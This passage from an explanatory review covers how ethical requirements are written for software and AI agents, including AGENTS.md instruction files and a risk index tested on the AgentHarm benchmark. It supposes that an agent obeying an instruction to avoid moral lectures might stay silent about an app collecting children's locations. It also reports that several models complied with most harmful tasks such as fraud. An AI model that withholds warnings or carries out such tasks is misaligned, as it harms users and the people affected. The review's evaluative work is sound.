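Ethical user stories are another way to draft requirements. They take a form familiar to programmers: "As a user, I want my data anonymised so that my privacy is protected." In *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026) ran two three-hour workshops in which ten researchers wrote such stories for a fitness app, using a description and cards, and turned them into requirements. The researchers also played managers and developers. ChatGPT generated requirements from the same materials, and from the researchers' stories where they existed.

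The exercise produced 869 requirements, 249 from the ten people and 620 from ChatGPT. The people concentrated on broad aims, while ChatGPT mostly wrote small, concrete tasks. Both wrote little about stakeholder analysis, which means identifying whom the app affects. ChatGPT sometimes wrongly treated the card on that topic as a principle to satisfy instead of a prompt to think about stakeholders.

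A chatbot can write 620 requirements for one fitness app, so a high count is no longer much of an achievement. Someone has to remove the duplicates and irrelevant items, and Agbese and colleagues note that this review can strain a development team. A hospital with that many requirements for its ward robot might easily overlook the one about patients who can't speak.

### Requirements that a tester could check

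There is less evidence that these methods make requirements testable, and most of it consists of examples. For the sign-language app, the single prompt produced a requirement to encrypt video "both in transit and at rest", while the four agents named particular encryption standards, which a tester can check. For fake reviews, the agents also set a checkable limit of 72 hours for answering appeals against a review's removal.

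Nobody has justified the 72 hours or the eight seconds for an "acceptable" search. Three days may be far too long for a small shop that loses its only good reviews on a Friday. For other values, such as the largest acceptable difference between groups, the agents left a marked gap for a person to fill. A gap is safer than an invented number because it shows that someone still has to decide, but the researchers had not told the agents when to leave one.

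A requirement can also become testable by becoming narrower. In the fitness-app workshops, a story about keeping data private led to the requirement that users be able to delete their data at any time. This is easy to test, but an app could pass and still sell a user's heart-rate data to an insurer before she deletes it. The finished hierarchy likewise puts compliance with European data-protection law at the top of its privacy branch, although the law was supposed to be one way of protecting privacy.

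Agbese and colleagues checked the requirements through discussion and did not build or deploy the app. They also developed the hierarchy they were assessing. The closest thing to a measurement of quality is still the test of the tool for writing explainability requirements, which found no significant difference.

### What developers do when nobody is running a workshop

Literature reviews suggest that most methods stop too early in development to affect the finished product. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 studies, and Razieh Alidoosti and colleagues reviewed work on ethics in software engineering in 2022. Both reviews found growing interest in the requirements and design phases, but little support for programming and later stages. A review of papers can show what researchers have proposed, but not how often companies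 use it.

Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2023), in *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems*, examined four systematic reviews of general frameworks for ethical AI and found that many of the frameworks leave out requirements engineering. A company could therefore adopt one of these frameworks and still have no procedure for turning "fairness" into requirements a programmer can implement.

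People who make software also lack a practice-based understanding of values, and values are difficult to measure over time, according to Maria Angela Ferrario and Emily Winter. Wilson (2023) summarises their work in *Applying Human Values Theory to Software Evolution*. Khan Mohammad Habibullah, Gregory Gay and Jennifer Horkoff studied how practitioners use non-functional requirements for machine learning. Later researchers cite their 2023 paper as evidence that trust and explainability remain underspecified in autonomous systems. If practitioners struggle to specify explainability, which has definitions and a research community, they will probably struggle more to specify respect for a patient.

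Instruction files for coding agents show what developers write when no researcher has asked them to think about ethics. Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software, and many projects keep instructions for them in a file, often named AGENTS.md. By May 2026, more than 60,000 open-source projects used this format. For *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) searched for files with ethical content, inspected 25 projects and published excerpts from six. The table gives shortened versions of the instructions, grouped by wording.

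| Project | Instruction | Kind, as worded |
|---|---|---|
| ez-recipes-web | Keep a human in the loop, take accountability for changes and be transparent | Quality |
| awesome-copilot | Build accessible, ethical and fair systems, and test them for bias with a list of names | Quality, with a test |
| DHCP | Avoid moral lectures and unsolicited opinions | Limit |
| haxtheweb/create | Maximise accessibility, and use less data and battery power | Quality |
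| home-assistant/core | Use objective, non-discriminatory language, and write for non-native English speakers | Quality |
| magentaA11y | Use respectful and inclusive language, and be aware of bias | Quality |

Most of these seem to be qualities, though "non-discriminatory" could equally be a limit. Treude and colleagues doubt that an agent can work out what specifically to do from an instruction such as "be transparent". The agent might comment every line of code, write a longer final summary, or do nothing differently.

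The bias test is much more specific. It lists five names, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, and the agent has to look for different outcomes among people with the same qualifications. This is close to a fit criterion, but it doesn't specify how large a difference matters when the outcome is a score. Lakshmi is also the only clearly female first name on the list, so a program that treated women worse could appear to be biased against Indians.

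The instruction to avoid moral lectures may have been meant only to stop an agent from preaching. But an agent following it might notice a program collecting children's locations and keep quiet, because it takes a warning to be an unsolicited opinion. A value that one developer adds for politeness can thus weaken another that nobody wrote down.

Six examples found by searching for ethical content can't show how common such instructions are. Treude and colleagues cite a separate study of 2,303 instruction files, which found that even security and performance rarely appeared. They did not test whether agents obey the instructions, but they propose comparing agents' behaviour with and without the files. That experiment would be fairly easy to run and more informative than collecting further excerpts.

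### Less harm in use

None of these studies followed a system into ordinary use to find out whether it harmed fewer people. The nearest attempt is a simulation by Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, published in September 2026. They use goal models to specify, before release, when an AI agent should carry on alone, when it should act more cautiously, and when it should hand over to a person. The decision depends largely on a risk index:

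risk = persistence × sensitivity ÷ trust

Persistence grows with the number of times the agent has recently prompted someone. Sensitivity rises when the person responds slowly, refuses or gives up. Trust starts at 1 and falls as the risk accumulates. In their example, a system reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected 5, refuses a fifth of the prompts and abandons a tenth, which gives a sensitivity of 1.58. After five prompts, persistence is 0.212 and trust has fallen to 0.6, so the risk is

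0.212 × 1.58 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.56

At 0.6 the system must interrupt what it is doing or switch to a safer mode, and a sixth prompt would push the level past 0.6. At a higher, critical level it must escalate to a caregiver or an emergency service. This turns a quality goal such as "do not pester the resident" into a threshold that engineers can test before anyone uses the system.

The same formula would work rather badly for the ward's patient on the floor. Each time she refuses help, her refusal rate pushes the index up, and if the robot keeps asking, it eventually has to fetch somebody, so her refusals help bring about what she is refusing. That may be the right outcome if she is confused, but the index would rise in the same way if she had made a firm decision.

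The researchers ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each, with invented users. In a scenario where a sensor freezes without warning, their method never failed silently, while a system that relied on sensors alone did so in 96 per cent of runs. Their method also detected risk after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72 for the sensor-only system. These large differences are not very surprising, since their method had a second source of information and the other system's only source had stopped working. The simulation was more useful for choosing a threshold. Silent failures stayed close to zero with the threshold at 0.7 or below, but occurred in more than a fifth of runs at 0.8.

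Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the index to recorded runs of seven language models on 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a set of tasks that ask an agent to do something harmful, such as committing fraud. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of harmful tasks blocked rose from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent, an increase of 14 scenarios. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 95.5 to 100 per cent. Without the index, the other five models refused fewer than 7 per cent of the tasks, and adding it made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that their method can strengthen a model's safety training but can't replace it.

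Even the gain for the two safer models is uncertain. The researchers gave the index a severity weight for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4.0 for copyright, but an agent at work would first have to recognise that a request belonged to one of those categories. The reported results also cover only harmful tasks, so a system that blocked every request would have scored 100 per cent. Because the researchers applied the index to old recordings, no agent had to change its plans in response.

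The studies of TM, the body-sensor network and the assistive robot did not measure harm in use either. In most of this work, including the four studies here that tested a method, the people who devised the method also evaluated it. Their results may still be correct, but they chose the example, the comparison and the measure of success, and each choice can unintentionally favour their method.

A proper test of quality goals would need several teams using them and several using a conventional approach. Suppose researchers compared only two robots, and the one built with quality goals ignored 1 per cent of refusals while the conventionally built one ignored 3 per cent. With thousands of recorded refusals, they could establish that the first robot was better, but not that quality goals were the reason, because its team may simply have had better engineers. The test would also need people outside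 the teams, including patients, to decide what counts as harm.

A group of hospitals that buys robots from different suppliers could start more cheaply by recording ignored refusals, unanswered falls and complaints in the same way for every robot, and asking each supplier how it set its ethical requirements. Careful suppliers might be more likely to use methods such as workshops, so a difference in the records would not prove that the methods work. If there were no difference, the hospitals would have good reason to question whether the workshops were useful.
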